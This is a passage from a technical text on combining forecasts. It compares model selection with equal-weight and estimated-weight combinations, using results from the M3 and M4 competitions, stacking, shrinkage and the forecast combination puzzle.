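Fildes and Petropoulos compared selecting a single method with equal-weight averaging on 998 monthly series from the M3 competition. They used 12 standard methods, including exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and formed all 4,083 possible pools of two or more. For each series, they selected a method by one of four rules. The table gives the share of pools with an average error correlation below 0.7 in which selection beat the equal-weight average.

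| Selection rule | 2–4 methods | 5–8 methods | 9–12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the training data | 33% | 39% | 45% |
| Lowest one-month-ahead validation error | 75% | 81% | 91% |
| Lowest validation error at each horizon separately | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| Lowest validation error averaged over 18 horizons | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Training fit was a poor basis for choosing a model because it favors models that follow past noise. Choosing by average error over all 18 horizons worked better than choosing separately for each horizon, probably because each choice then drew on many more errors and was less noisy.

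These shares are weaker evidence for selection than they appear, because the pools all drew on the same 12 methods and the same series, so they were far from independent. Several methods also ignored seasonality, although 608 of the series were seasonal. The median percentage error was 9.8% for the naive forecast and 7.4% for Theta, one of the best methods. Larger pools were more likely to include poor methods, which made the average less accurate but which selection could avoid. With two other error measures, selection won less often in some groups of series, mostly in the larger pools.

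The gains were also modest. Always choosing the best method in hindsight would have reduced the median percentage error by 29%, from 7.5% for a standard form of exponential smoothing to 5.3%. The best practical strategy cut the error by 4.7%. Fildes and Petropoulos identified that strategy from its results on the test data, so even this figure may be somewhat optimistic. When they applied it to 251 product series from a British company, it reduced the error by 5%, but the equal-weight average did better than selection.

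Selection also did better against the average when the rankings of methods were stable. Fildes and Petropoulos measured how closely the ranking at each origin agreed with the overall ranking. In the quarter of series with the most stable rankings, selection had 8.7% lower error than the average. In the rest of the series, the average was usually more accurate, although the selection rule that used all 18 horizons did about as well in pools with highly correlated errors.

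Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, asked whether the advantage of combining is lower risk. Using all 3,003 series of the M3 competition, they found that the best individual methods, identified in hindsight, were as accurate as the best combinations. But when they used a simple criterion to choose in advance, the selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected individual methods, and their accuracy varied less. Even a poorly chosen combination does not leave the forecaster dependent on a single model. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, also concluded from statistical tests that the competition had not proved combinations to be better than the methods they contained. This is compatible with the advantage Hibon and Evgeniou found, because a combination can be safer than a selected method without beating the best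 one.

Selection has had mixed results with newer models. Bosch and colleagues tested it on 50 datasets, using a pool that included neural networks and a foundation model. Its average quantile loss was 1.001 times that of the median forecast, but it was the best of eight representative methods on nine datasets, while the median was best on three. This fits a strategy whose large gains from correct choices are offset by its wrong ones.

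Thierry and Rochet tested six foundation models, some of them fine-tuned, on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. Their general selection procedure, applied to every case, had an average rank of 38.0 among 130 entries, worse than the 33.8 of the best of the six models used throughout. This comparison favors the single model, since nobody could have been sure beforehand which one would be best overall. The procedure also sometimes used a blend, so the result doesn't measure selection alone.

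### When to keep a single model

For two models, the formulas above show how reliable selection has to be. Let p be the probability of choosing the worse model, with q and r again the RMSE ratio and the error correlation. Selection has an expected squared error of $\sigma_1^2+p(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)$. This is lower than the squared error of the equal-weight average when

$$p<\frac{q^2+2rq-3}{4(q^2-1)}$$

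| Error correlation r | Weaker RMSE 20% higher | 50% higher | 100% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 15% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 27% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 39% | 38% |

Each cell gives the highest probability of picking the worse model at which selection still beats equal weights. "Never" means that the average beats even the better model. At a correlation of 0.9, selection can pick the worse model a third of the time and still beat equal weights.

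Using many validation windows reduces S, but this helps only if the models' ranking in those windows holds in the future. A model that leads in most windows, including the recent ones, is a safer choice than one whose average depends on a single very good period.

Selection also makes sense when most of the models in the pool are poor, as in many of the pools Fildes and Petropoulos studied. But a forecaster can often do better by removing the poor models and averaging the rest. Wang and colleagues describe a rule that ranks the models and excludes those ranked below a sharp drop in performance. On four diverse collections of data, it beat both selecting one model and combining them all.

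Limited computing power is another reason to select a single model, though validation also takes computation. With ten models and eight validation windows, selection requires 80 model fits for validation and then one fit per forecast. Equal weighting requires no validation but ten fits per forecast. If every fit takes the same amount of computation, selection uses less in total from the ninth forecast onwards. The saving shrinks if the ranking keeps changing and the forecaster has to repeat the validation often.

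## Turning validation scores into weights

Single-best selection uses the validation scores only to find the top model and ignores how close the others came. Weighting schemes also use the other models' scores, and they differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate. Rank weights need only the order of the models, whereas stacking may have to estimate thousands of parameters. A scheme that estimates more can come closer to the best possible weights when there is plenty of data, but it is more exposed to estimation error when there is little.

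In the example used below, models A, B and C have validation losses of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.20.

### Weights from the scores alone

Rank weights are proportional to one over each model's rank, so A, B and C get 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 55%, 27% and 18% after scaling. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, point out that a few extreme forecasts seldom change a ranking much, although they can greatly inflate an average loss. But ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between models' losses. Losses of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 would give the same three weights, and if B then improved from 0.81 to 0.79, its weight would double.

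Inverse-loss weights respond to the size of the gaps. With an exponent β, the formula is

$$w_i=\frac{s_i^{-\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^{-\beta}}$$

An exponent β of 1 gives weights of 39%, 35% and 26%, and an exponent of 2 gives 45%, 35% and 20%. The weights are equal when β is zero and approach single-best selection as β grows. The effect of the exponent depends on the loss it applies to, since an exponent of 1 on mean squared errors gives the same weights as an exponent of 2 on RMSEs.

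Inverse-loss weights only make sense if a loss of zero means a perfect forecast. If an analyst first rescales the three losses to run from 0 to 1, they become 0, 0.25 and 1, and the formula divides by zero for A. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to each loss. A gets 95% of the weight if the constant is 0.01, and more than 99.99% if it is 0.000001. Losses of 0.800, 0.801 and 0.804 would rescale to the same three numbers, so even a trivial lead would produce something close to single-best selection.

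Exponential weights, also called softmax weights, have a temperature θ instead of an exponent:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-s_i/\theta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-s_j/\theta}}$$

| Rule | A (0.80) | B (0.90) | C (1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (β = 0, or very high θ) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse loss, β = 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Inverse loss, β = 2 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Inverse loss, β = 10 | 75% | 23% | 1% |
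| Exponential, θ = 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Exponential, θ = 0.5 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Exponential, θ = 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Inverse-loss weighting is the same as exponential weighting applied to the logarithm of the loss, with a temperature of 1/β. It therefore depends on the ratios between losses, while exponential weighting depends on their differences. Multiplying every loss by ten leaves inverse-loss weights unchanged, but exponential weights with θ = 1 would change from 39%, 35% and 26% to 72%, 27% and 1%. A forecaster who uses one temperature for many series should therefore use a scaled loss such as MASE.

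The temperature should also depend on the noise in the scores. At θ = 0.1, A gets 2.7 times the weight of B. If the difference between their losses has a standard error of 0.1, that is a large gap in weight for a lead of one standard error.

Some statisticians compute exponential weights from Akaike's information criterion (AIC) instead of validation data. AIC measures how well a model fits its training data and adds a penalty for each parameter. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−ΔAIC/2), where ΔAIC is its AIC minus the lowest AIC in the pool. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which combining exponential smoothing models with these weights gave more accurate forecasts than using AIC to select one model. The method is useful for short series, but it requires a likelihood for every model, computed on the same data, which rules out many mixed pools. On long series, it usually gives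 nearly all the weight to one model, because differences in AIC tend to grow with the number of observations.

### Adding the correlations

None of these rules accounts for correlation between the models' errors. The optimal weights derived earlier do, and replacing the true error variances and correlations in them with estimates from the validation errors gives what are called plug-in weights. If the three losses are RMSEs and every pair of models has the same error correlation, the plug-in weights are as follows.

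| Estimated correlation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 35.4% | 19.9% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 36.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 94.9% | 40.5% | −35.4% |
| 0.9 | 131.9% | 44.3% | −76.2% |

The first row is inverse-square weighting, which is the optimal formula with correlations ignored. The other rows show how much the result depends on the correlation, which is hard to estimate. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the forecaster estimates 0.8, the combination has a mean squared error of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for equal weights and 0.64 for A alone. The number of estimates needed also grows quickly, from six for three models (three variances and three correlations) to 66 for eleven. If there are fewer validation errors than models, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations for this reason, and Wang and colleagues report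 that larger follow-up studies supported them.

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that a forecaster can get such weights from an ordinary regression of past outcomes on past forecasts:

$$y_t=a+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\hat y_{i,t}+\varepsilon_t$$

Granger and Ramanathan considered three versions. The first has no constant a and requires the weights to sum to one, in which case least squares gives exactly the plug-in weights in the table. The second has no constant and leaves the weights unrestricted. The third also leaves the weights unrestricted but includes a constant, and they preferred it because the constant can remove a bias that all the models share.

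When the forecasts are highly correlated, as they nearly always are, small changes in the sample cause large shifts in the unrestricted coefficients, a problem Weiss and colleagues call "bouncing betas". One remedy is to minimise absolute instead of squared errors. This gives more weight to a model that is usually accurate but occasionally misses by a wide margin, which may not suit every user. Another is constrained least squares, which requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. It does not correct for shared bias, but Weiss and colleagues say it often forecasts better than the unrestricted regression. In two comparisons reviewed by Wang and colleagues, regression with non-negative weights was at least as accurate and robust as the simple average, and better than the other regressions.

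### Greedy selection and stacking

A regression has to minimise a loss that its solver can handle. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2004), in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, introduced a search that works with any performance measure, and they designed it for libraries of thousands of models. In the version that forecasting software commonly uses, the steps are:

1. Start with the model that has the lowest validation loss.
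2. For each model in the pool, compute the validation loss of the simple average of the current ensemble plus one more copy of that model.
3. Add the model that gives the lowest loss, even if the ensemble already contains it.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Each model's weight is the share of rounds in which the search chose it.

Suppose A, B and C have error correlations of 0.5 and the loss is mean squared error. The search starts with A (loss 0.640), then adds B (0.543), A (0.534), B (0.543) and A (0.533). After these five rounds the weights are 60%, 40% and 0%. The optimal weights of 60.0%, 36.9% and 3.1% give a loss of 0.532, so five rounds get close to the minimum. Because the loss can rise between rounds, as it did slightly in the fourth, an implementation can return the best ensemble it found.

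Greedy selection can't produce negative weights, and stopping early limits how closely it fits the validation data. With n rounds, every weight is a multiple of 1/n, so models that would otherwise get a very small weight usually get zero. But with thousands of candidates and few validation windows, the search will select some models that scored well only by luck, just as single-best selection does.

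The regressions above are the linear form of stacking. The combining model, or stacker, has to be trained on held-out forecasts, or it will give most of the weight to whichever base model best memorised its training data. Bosch and colleagues therefore train the stacker on every base model's forecasts from all the rolling-origin windows, paired with the actual outcomes. To combine several stackers, they train the stackers on all the windows but the last, fit a further model on the last window to weight them, and then retrain the stackers on every window.

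*An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses a linear stacker to combine a neural network trained across all the series with three statistical models. It fits the weights by lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and can set some to exactly zero. On the weekly series of the M4 competition, the ensemble's average percentage error was lower than every original entrant's. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because the entrants had forecast without seeing the outcomes and this design was chosen because it performed best across seven weekly datasets.

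Nonlinear stackers can learn rules that no fixed weights express, such as relying on A whenever C is far above the other two. Neural networks and boosted trees are the usual choices. A tree-based stacker predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so it can't follow a growing series to new highs unless the analyst rescales the data first. Early evidence for nonlinear combination was encouraging, but Wang and colleagues note that it came from fewer than ten time series, which the original researchers may have picked because the method worked on them. In the much larger test by Bosch and colleagues, nonlinear stackers had a slightly higher average quantile loss than the median forecast, while linear ones had a lower loss. Nonlinear stackers also took longer to train, typically 27 seconds against 11 for linear stackers and 2 for performance-based weights.

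### Keeping the weights under control

Requiring weights to be non-negative changes the whole solution, so it matters how the forecaster imposes the constraint. At a correlation of 0.8, the plug-in weights were 95%, 41% and −35%. Setting C's weight to zero and rescaling the others gives 70% and 30%. Solving the problem again with the constraint gives 79% and 21%, which lowers the mean squared error slightly, from 0.628 to 0.626. The unconstrained weights would reach 0.569, but only if the correlation really is 0.8.

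Floors and caps prevent a scheme from relying too much on one model or dropping another too soon, but they are easy to implement wrongly. For example, the inverse-loss weights with an exponent of 10 are 75%, 23% and 1%. With a cap of 60% and a floor of 10%, clipping changes them to 60%, 23% and 10%, which sum to 93%. Dividing by that total raises the largest weight to 64%, above the cap. The missing weight should instead go only to models that are not at a limit. Here that is the second model, so the final weights are 60%, 30% and 10%.

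Shrinkage moves every weight part of the way towards equality:

$$w_i^{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\lambda)\,w_i+\frac{\lambda}{k}$$

With λ = 0.5, the inverse-square weights become 39%, 34% and 27%, almost the same as plain inverse-loss weights. Unstable weights change much more, from 95%, 41% and −35% to 64%, 37% and −1%. Forecasters can choose λ on later validation windows or let it depend on the amount of data. Wang and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that does the latter by taking a weighted average of the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix and the inverse of one assumed in advance. If the assumed matrix counts as 60 observations and there are 20 validation errors, the data count for a quarter of the average. Assuming equal variances and equal correlations pulls the weights towards equality.

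Weak models can also dominate a large pool because there are many of them. If eight more models with a loss of 1.20 are added to the example, inverse-loss weighting reduces A's weight from 39% to 13% and gives the nine weakest models a combined 76%. Squaring the losses only reduces their share to 69%. Dropping the poor models before computing weights solves this. One procedure in Wang and colleagues' review uses lasso regression to remove models, then shrinks the remaining weights towards equality.

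### Weights that differ by horizon, quantile or series

A single set of weights gives each model the same influence in every forecast, even though its relative accuracy may vary. For example, ARIMA may be best for the next hour and a seasonal model for the next day, or one model may have a good median forecast but prediction intervals that are too narrow. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023) let the weights vary by series, forecast step and quantile.

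The number of weights then grows quickly. Hasson and colleagues use an electricity dataset with 321 series, and forecasting it over 24 hours at three quantiles with six models requires 138,672 weights. One validation window contains only 7,704 outcomes, or one for every 18 weights. They therefore add penalties that control how much the weights may vary across series, steps and quantiles. A very strong penalty on variation across series, for example, forces all the series to share the same weights at each step and quantile.

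They hold out two successive validation windows. For each penalty setting, they learn weights on the earlier window and score them on the later one. They keep the setting with the lowest loss, relearn the weights on the later window, and apply them to the test period. With a single window for both learning and scoring, they would always choose no penalty, because penalties can only worsen the fit to the data used to learn the weights.

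Hasson and colleagues also prove that choosing among stackers by validation loss can't do much worse than the best stacker in the set. For a finite set, the error term grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The theorem assumes independent observations, but successive windows of a time series are not independent, and they say the result does not apply directly to forecasting. The practical evidence comes from their tests on five datasets, scored by quantile loss (lower is better).

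| Dataset | Equal weights | Median | Single best | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Store sales | 0.156 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.166 |
| M4 daily series | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Road traffic | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia page visits | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.319 |

On four datasets, the learned weights had 18% to 38% lower loss than equal weights and 5% to 20% lower loss than single-best selection. The advantage over equal weights is partly because equal weights were a weak benchmark. On the M4 daily series, one model's loss was about three times that of any other, and equal weights did worse than five of the six models. Removing that model would have improved the equal-weight average a lot.

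On store sales, the learned weights did worse than all the simple rules in the table, with a loss 38% higher than the single best model's. The horizon there was 90 days, compared with 7 to 24 steps elsewhere. A pattern learned from one 90-day window may well not hold in the next, which can fall in a different season. Removing the penalties raised the loss further, to 0.198, whereas on electricity demand the version without penalties did slightly better.

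Hasson and colleagues also added artificial noise to the models' forecasts, making each model unreliable for certain series, steps or quantiles. When the noise varied by series, the loss from equal weights on electricity demand more than doubled, to 0.134, while the loss from learned weights barely changed, at 0.051. Because they used the same noise in every window, the experiment shows that the method can find a stable pattern of unreliability, but not how often real models have one.

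Weights that differ by quantile can also produce impossible forecasts, in which a higher quantile has a lower value. Suppose model A's median is 110 and its 0.9 quantile is 120, while model B's are 100 and 108. If A gets all the weight for the median and B gets all the weight for the 0.9 quantile, the combined 0.9 quantile of 108 is below the combined median of 110. Sorting the combined quantiles restores the order. Using the same non-negative weights for every quantile avoids the problem, provided that each model's own quantiles are in order.

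### A complete case from the M4 competition

Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, describe a performance-weighted system that came third in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series ranging from yearly to hourly. They first sorted the series into 13 classes by frequency and, for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, by whether a statistical test found a trend or seasonality. They gave the weekly, daily and hourly series one class each, partly because splitting small groups risked fitting noise.

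The initial pool contained naive forecasts, exponential smoothing, ARIMA, the Theta method and linear trends. For each class, they combined all the models and measured the error on held-out data. They then tried removing the models one at a time, starting with the least accurate, and restored a model if removing it increased the combination's error. The best combination was never the whole pool or just a few top performers. The simplest naive forecast often improved the combination even where it was the worst single model, which can happen when a weak model's errors differ enough from the others'.

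To weight the models for an individual series, Pawlikowski and Chorowska made one-step-ahead forecasts from several recent origins, for example 3 for yearly data and 10 for monthly data. They scored these forecasts with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. They used inverse-square weights for most classes of series, plain inverse-loss weights for hourly series, and weights proportional to exp(1/s) for weekly series, where s is the sMAPE as a fraction. The exponential weights are very sensitive to the scale of the errors. Errors of 8%, 9% and 12% give weights of 79%, 20% and 1%, while errors of 0.8%, 0.9% and 1.2% give almost all the weight to the first model.

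Their worked example combines eight models to forecast a quarterly series with a steady upward trend. ARIMA and two forms of exponential smoothing received weights of 19% to 21% each, two Theta models about 15% each, and a model that always forecasts the historical mean only 0.05%. Over the next eight quarters, the combination had an sMAPE of 0.18%, compared with 0.65% for the best single model. Some models had forecast too much growth and others too little.

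In the eighth quarter, the weighted forecast was 0.5% too low, while an equally weighted forecast would have been 3.8% too low. Leaving out the historical-mean model would have reduced the equal-weight error to 1.6%. More than half of the benefit of weighting in that quarter therefore came from giving almost no weight to one obviously unsuitable model.

The competition's main score averages a method's sMAPE and MASE after dividing each by the value for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement over that forecast. *N-BEATS* (2019) reports overall scores of 0.841 for the weighted ensemble, 0.821 for the winner, 0.838 for second place and 0.861 for the best purely statistical model.

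The weights account for only part of the third-place result. The weighted combination produced only 6% of the daily forecasts. For 61% of the daily series, Pawlikowski and Chorowska used the naive forecast alone, and for the other 33% they copied what had followed a closely matching stretch of another series. They used the same matching method for 40% of the hourly series. But in their later checks against the competition's test data, changing the weight function had a major effect on accuracy in each of the three largest groups (yearly, quarterly and monthly).

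## Why estimated weights often lose to equal weights

If a forecaster knew the true error covariances, the optimal weights could never do worse than equal weights. But forecasters have to estimate those covariances, and combinations with estimated weights are often less accurate than the simple average. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, called this the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* quotes their description of it as the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

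Stock and Watson's data were quarterly and ran from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors of output growth per country. Forecasts from a single predictor were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past. Combinations often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stationary environment, in which past accuracy should be a useful guide.

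Survey forecasts gave a similar result. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters to compare equal weights with performance weights, least-squares weights, Bayesian shrinkage and several other schemes. Only a few schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. With so many schemes tested on one record, though, some would probably have beaten the average by luck.

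### What noise in the weights costs

Most explanations begin with sampling error. Smith and Wallis (2009) analysed the case in which equal weights on two forecasts are optimal, so any estimated weight differs from one half only by chance. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) restate the result in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, where estimation raises the mean squared error by about the mean squared distance between the equal-weight and estimated-weight combinations.

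Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, extended this to any optimal weight by treating the estimated weight as a random variable. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of two unbiased models, and V(w) the error variance with a fixed weight w, as before. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ is independent of the new forecasts, the combination has a mean squared error of

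$$V(E[\hat w])+\text{var}(\hat w)\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$$

The second term is the error added by estimating the weight. For the utility's ARIMA and exponential smoothing models with an error correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on ARIMA was 0.71, which gave a squared error 0.96 lower than equal weights. The variance of $e_1-e_2$ is 21. If the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of more than 0.21, estimation adds more error than the optimal weight would remove.

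How much past data does it take to estimate the weight that precisely? Let T be the number of past forecast errors. In a regression, the variance of the estimated weight is about $V(w^*)/(T\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2))$, so the estimation cost is about $V(w^*)/T$. One free weight therefore raises the squared error by a fraction 1/T. With m forecasts whose weights sum to one, there are m − 1 free weights, and Elliott and Liao give the expected squared error as

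$$\text{MSE}_{\text{estimated}}\approx\text{MSE}^*\left(1+\frac{m-1}{T}\right)$$

For the utility's two models, equal weights have 6.7% more squared error than optimal weights, so estimated weights need about 15 past errors to match the accuracy of equal weights.

A simulation by Claeskens and colleagues agrees with this formula. They generated series from a known process and combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and one on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimated optimal weights had an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights, close to the predicted 1/30. When the forecasts differed most in accuracy, estimated weights had about 16% lower variance than equal weights.

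Weights that ignored the correlation added almost nothing to the error when the forecasts were equally accurate, and reduced it by 14% when their accuracy differed most. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to leave out the correlations if one estimates weights at all.

Claeskens and colleagues also proved that a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased. This happens when the estimated weight on a model tends to be high when that model's forecast is high relative to the other's, which is possible because the weight and the forecasts depend on the same data. The bias was negligible in all their simulations, so it seems to be a minor part of the explanation. However, those simulations fixed the forecasting models' parameters at their true values, which removes one way for the bias to arise.

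### When the best weights move

Another explanation is that the optimal weights change over time, so weights estimated from past data are out of date. Elliott and Liao note that a regression on a long history then estimates the average of the optimal weights, not the weights needed for the next forecast.

Movement alone does not favor equal weights, though. With a fixed weight w, the extra squared error in any period is $(w-w_t^*)^2\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$, where $w_t^*$ is that period's optimal weight. If $\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$ is constant, averaging over time gives

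$$\left[(w-\bar w^*)^2+\text{var}(w_t^*)\right]\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$$

where $\bar w^*$ is the average optimal weight. The variance of the optimal weight adds the same amount to the error of every fixed weight. If ARIMA's optimal weight alternates between 0.43 and 1.00, a fixed weight of 0.71 still beats equal weights by 0.96.

Instability favors equal weights in two other ways. First, the average optimal weight may shift. If ARIMA's optimal weight falls from 0.71 to below 0.61, the midpoint between 0.71 and 0.5, the old estimate does worse than equal weights. Second, forecasters may discard old data, which makes the estimates noisier. With five models, cutting the history from 100 errors to the latest 25 raises the error added by estimating the weights from 4% to 16%. The same trade-off applies to methods that update the weights gradually.

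### How much there is to gain

Sampling error can explain the puzzle only if the potential gain from optimal weights is also small. With seven forecasts, the loss from estimating the weights is 6% for 100 past errors and 3% for 200. Nearly all of Elliott and Liao's random covariance matrices, described earlier, gave gains below 6%, and 90% gave gains below 3%. Collecting 200 errors for a quarterly series takes fifty years.

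Estimated weights did worse relative to equal weights as the number of forecasts grew, because the loss from estimating the weights increased while the distribution of gains from optimal weighting hardly changed. In one set of simulations with seven forecasts and 100 past errors, the average loss was 1.404 with the true optimal weights, 1.427 with equal weights and 1.495 with estimated weights.

Elliott and Liao then tested real forecasts of US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated weights always won within the sample used to estimate them, as they must, but the simple average won in about half of the groups out of sample. The formula predicts a near tie, since estimating two free weights from 40 errors reduces accuracy by 5%, about as much as the gains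 in the simulations. The groups share many members, so they amount to far fewer than 6,648 independent tests.

The gains in the simulations are small only if negative optimal weights are ruled out, and the survey data do not directly justify ruling them out. When Elliott and Liao allowed them, estimated weights had a lower average loss than equal weights in all 16 settings they tried. With seven forecasts, for example, the loss was 1.398 for estimated weights and 1.469 for equal weights. The two-model formulas showed that negative optimal weights are common when errors are highly correlated and differ in size. Estimation error therefore explains the success of equal weights well for pools of similar forecasters, but less well for pools in which some forecasts could offset the errors of others.

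### Dropping some forecasts and averaging the rest

Even without negative weights, equal weights can do badly when the pool is padded with near-copies of one forecast, the worst case described earlier. The optimal rule there is to average the other forecasts and ignore the copies, so Elliott and Liao proposed subset averaging. The forecaster computes the simple average of every subset above a minimum size, including the full pool, and uses the average with the lowest past squared error. The search still introduces estimation error, because a poor subset may look best by luck, but it considers far fewer possibilities than a regression that can choose any weights.

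The table gives average losses for seven forecasts and 100 past errors in this worst case.

| Forecasts worth keeping | Optimal weights, if known | Estimated weights | Subset averaging | Shrinkage | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.528 | 1.689 | 1.715 |
| 4 of 7 | 1.250 | 1.330 | 1.302 | 1.360 | 1.375 |
| 5 of 7 | 1.200 | 1.278 | 1.260 | 1.254 | 1.261 |
| 6 of 7 | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.232 | 1.181 | 1.183 |

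When only two forecasts are worth keeping, the full average has 14% more loss than the optimum. Estimating the weights adds only 6%, so even ordinary regression weights beat the full average. When six are worth keeping, the full average has only about 1.5% more loss than the optimum, and searching for the one forecast to drop adds more loss than dropping it would save. The full average then beats both subset averaging and estimated weights, though shrinkage is very slightly better.

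The design favors subset averaging because the best combination is the average of a subset. When covariances were instead drawn randomly and the optimal weights were non-negative, subset averaging had a loss of 1.464 for seven forecasts, better than estimated weights (1.495) but worse than the full average (1.427).

Diebold and Shin arrived at a similar rule in 2019 using a different method. Their "partially egalitarian" lasso sets some weights to zero and shrinks the others towards equality. When they applied it to the European Central Bank's survey, the best solution in hindsight discarded most of the forecasters and averaged the forecasts of the rest. They therefore proposed choosing and averaging a subset directly, which avoids having to choose the strength of the lasso penalty.

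### Fitting the models and the weights separately

Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to the usual two-step procedure, in which the forecaster first fits each model separately and then estimates the weights with the models held fixed. Their argument covers both testing and accuracy.

The usual significance test is bad at detecting differences between two combinations of the same fitted models, because even a large change in the weights barely changes the loss near the optimum. Frazier and colleagues prove that in large samples the test almost never detects a difference in weights much smaller than about $T^{-1/4}$, where T is now the total number of observations. Halving this threshold takes 16 times as much data. In one simulation the best weight was 0.25, but with samples under 1,000 observations the test rejected equal weights less than half the time. In another, where equal weights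 were only slightly wrong, the test rejected them in about 1% of trials with 5,000 observations, while a corrected test rejected them in 65%.

A finding of no significant difference is thus weak evidence that equal weights are as good as optimal ones. But low power cannot explain why equal weights so often have the lower measured error, and sampling error in the estimated weights remains the better explanation.

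In a one-step procedure, the forecaster chooses the model parameters and the weights together to minimise the loss of the combined forecast. The models may then fit worse individually but complement each other better. Frazier and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, this procedure beats both equal and optimal weights applied to separately fitted models.

Frazier and colleagues compared equal weights, estimated weights and the one-step combination on daily S&P 500 returns, using two models of changing volatility. They fitted the models to 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and tested them on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019. They measured accuracy with the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The average scores were 3.3481 for equal weights, 3.3459 for estimated weights and 3.3596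 for the one-step combination. Frazier and colleagues describe these as training scores, but they are probably test scores, because weights chosen to maximise the training score can't score below equal weights on the training data. The significance tests, which did use the later period, gave no evidence that estimated weights were better than equal ones (p = 0.83) and strong evidence that the one-step combination was better than either (p < 0.001).

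With only one weight to estimate from 3,783 days of data, noise in that weight should have had almost no effect on performance, so this example supports the view that separate fitting matters too. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) reports that fitting in two stages also makes a combination's performance vary more from sample to sample.

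One-step fitting is often impractical, however. A forecaster can't refit the human judgments in a survey, and jointly retraining a foundation model with ten other models would take a great deal of compute. The guarantee also applies only to large samples. On a short series, one-step fitting means estimating every parameter of every model at once, which risks overfitting.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to avoid estimating weights from a single short series. It trains a neural network on simulated series, each a mixture of an exponential smoothing series and an ARIMA series with a known, randomly drawn weight. The network learns to predict the weight and the next values without fitting either component model. The supply of simulated training data is unlimited, but the network may do badly on real series that do not resemble these mixtures.

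### Shrinkage and regularised weights

Forecasters who have to estimate weights in two steps can limit the harm from estimation error by shrinking the weights towards equality. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, shrinkage performed much like the full average. With random covariances and seven forecasts, its loss was 1.426, against 1.427 for the average. When only two of the seven forecasts were worth keeping, its loss was again close to that of the average, so it missed most of the available gain. Shrinkage is therefore a safe choice, but strong shrinkage can't take advantage of cases where the best weights are far from equal.

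Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past errors and also take account of how far apart the current forecasts are. Let $s_i$ now stand for the weight that past errors suggest for model i, and $\bar y$ for the simple average of the current forecasts. In the simplest version, the method chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

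$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i^2(\hat y_i-\bar y)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w_i-s_i)^2$$

The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average, and the second keeps the weights close to those from past errors. Su and colleagues set λ by rolling validation.

For the utility's forecasts of 100, 104 and 126, the method gives weights of 38%, 49% and 14% and a combined forecast of 105.5 when $s_i$ are the inverse-error weights and λ is 100. If a fault makes Prophet forecast 500, its weight falls only to 11% and the combined forecast rises to 146, which is better than the 174 from inverse-error weights but still far too high. The bad forecast pulls the average towards itself, so the two good forecasts look extreme as well.

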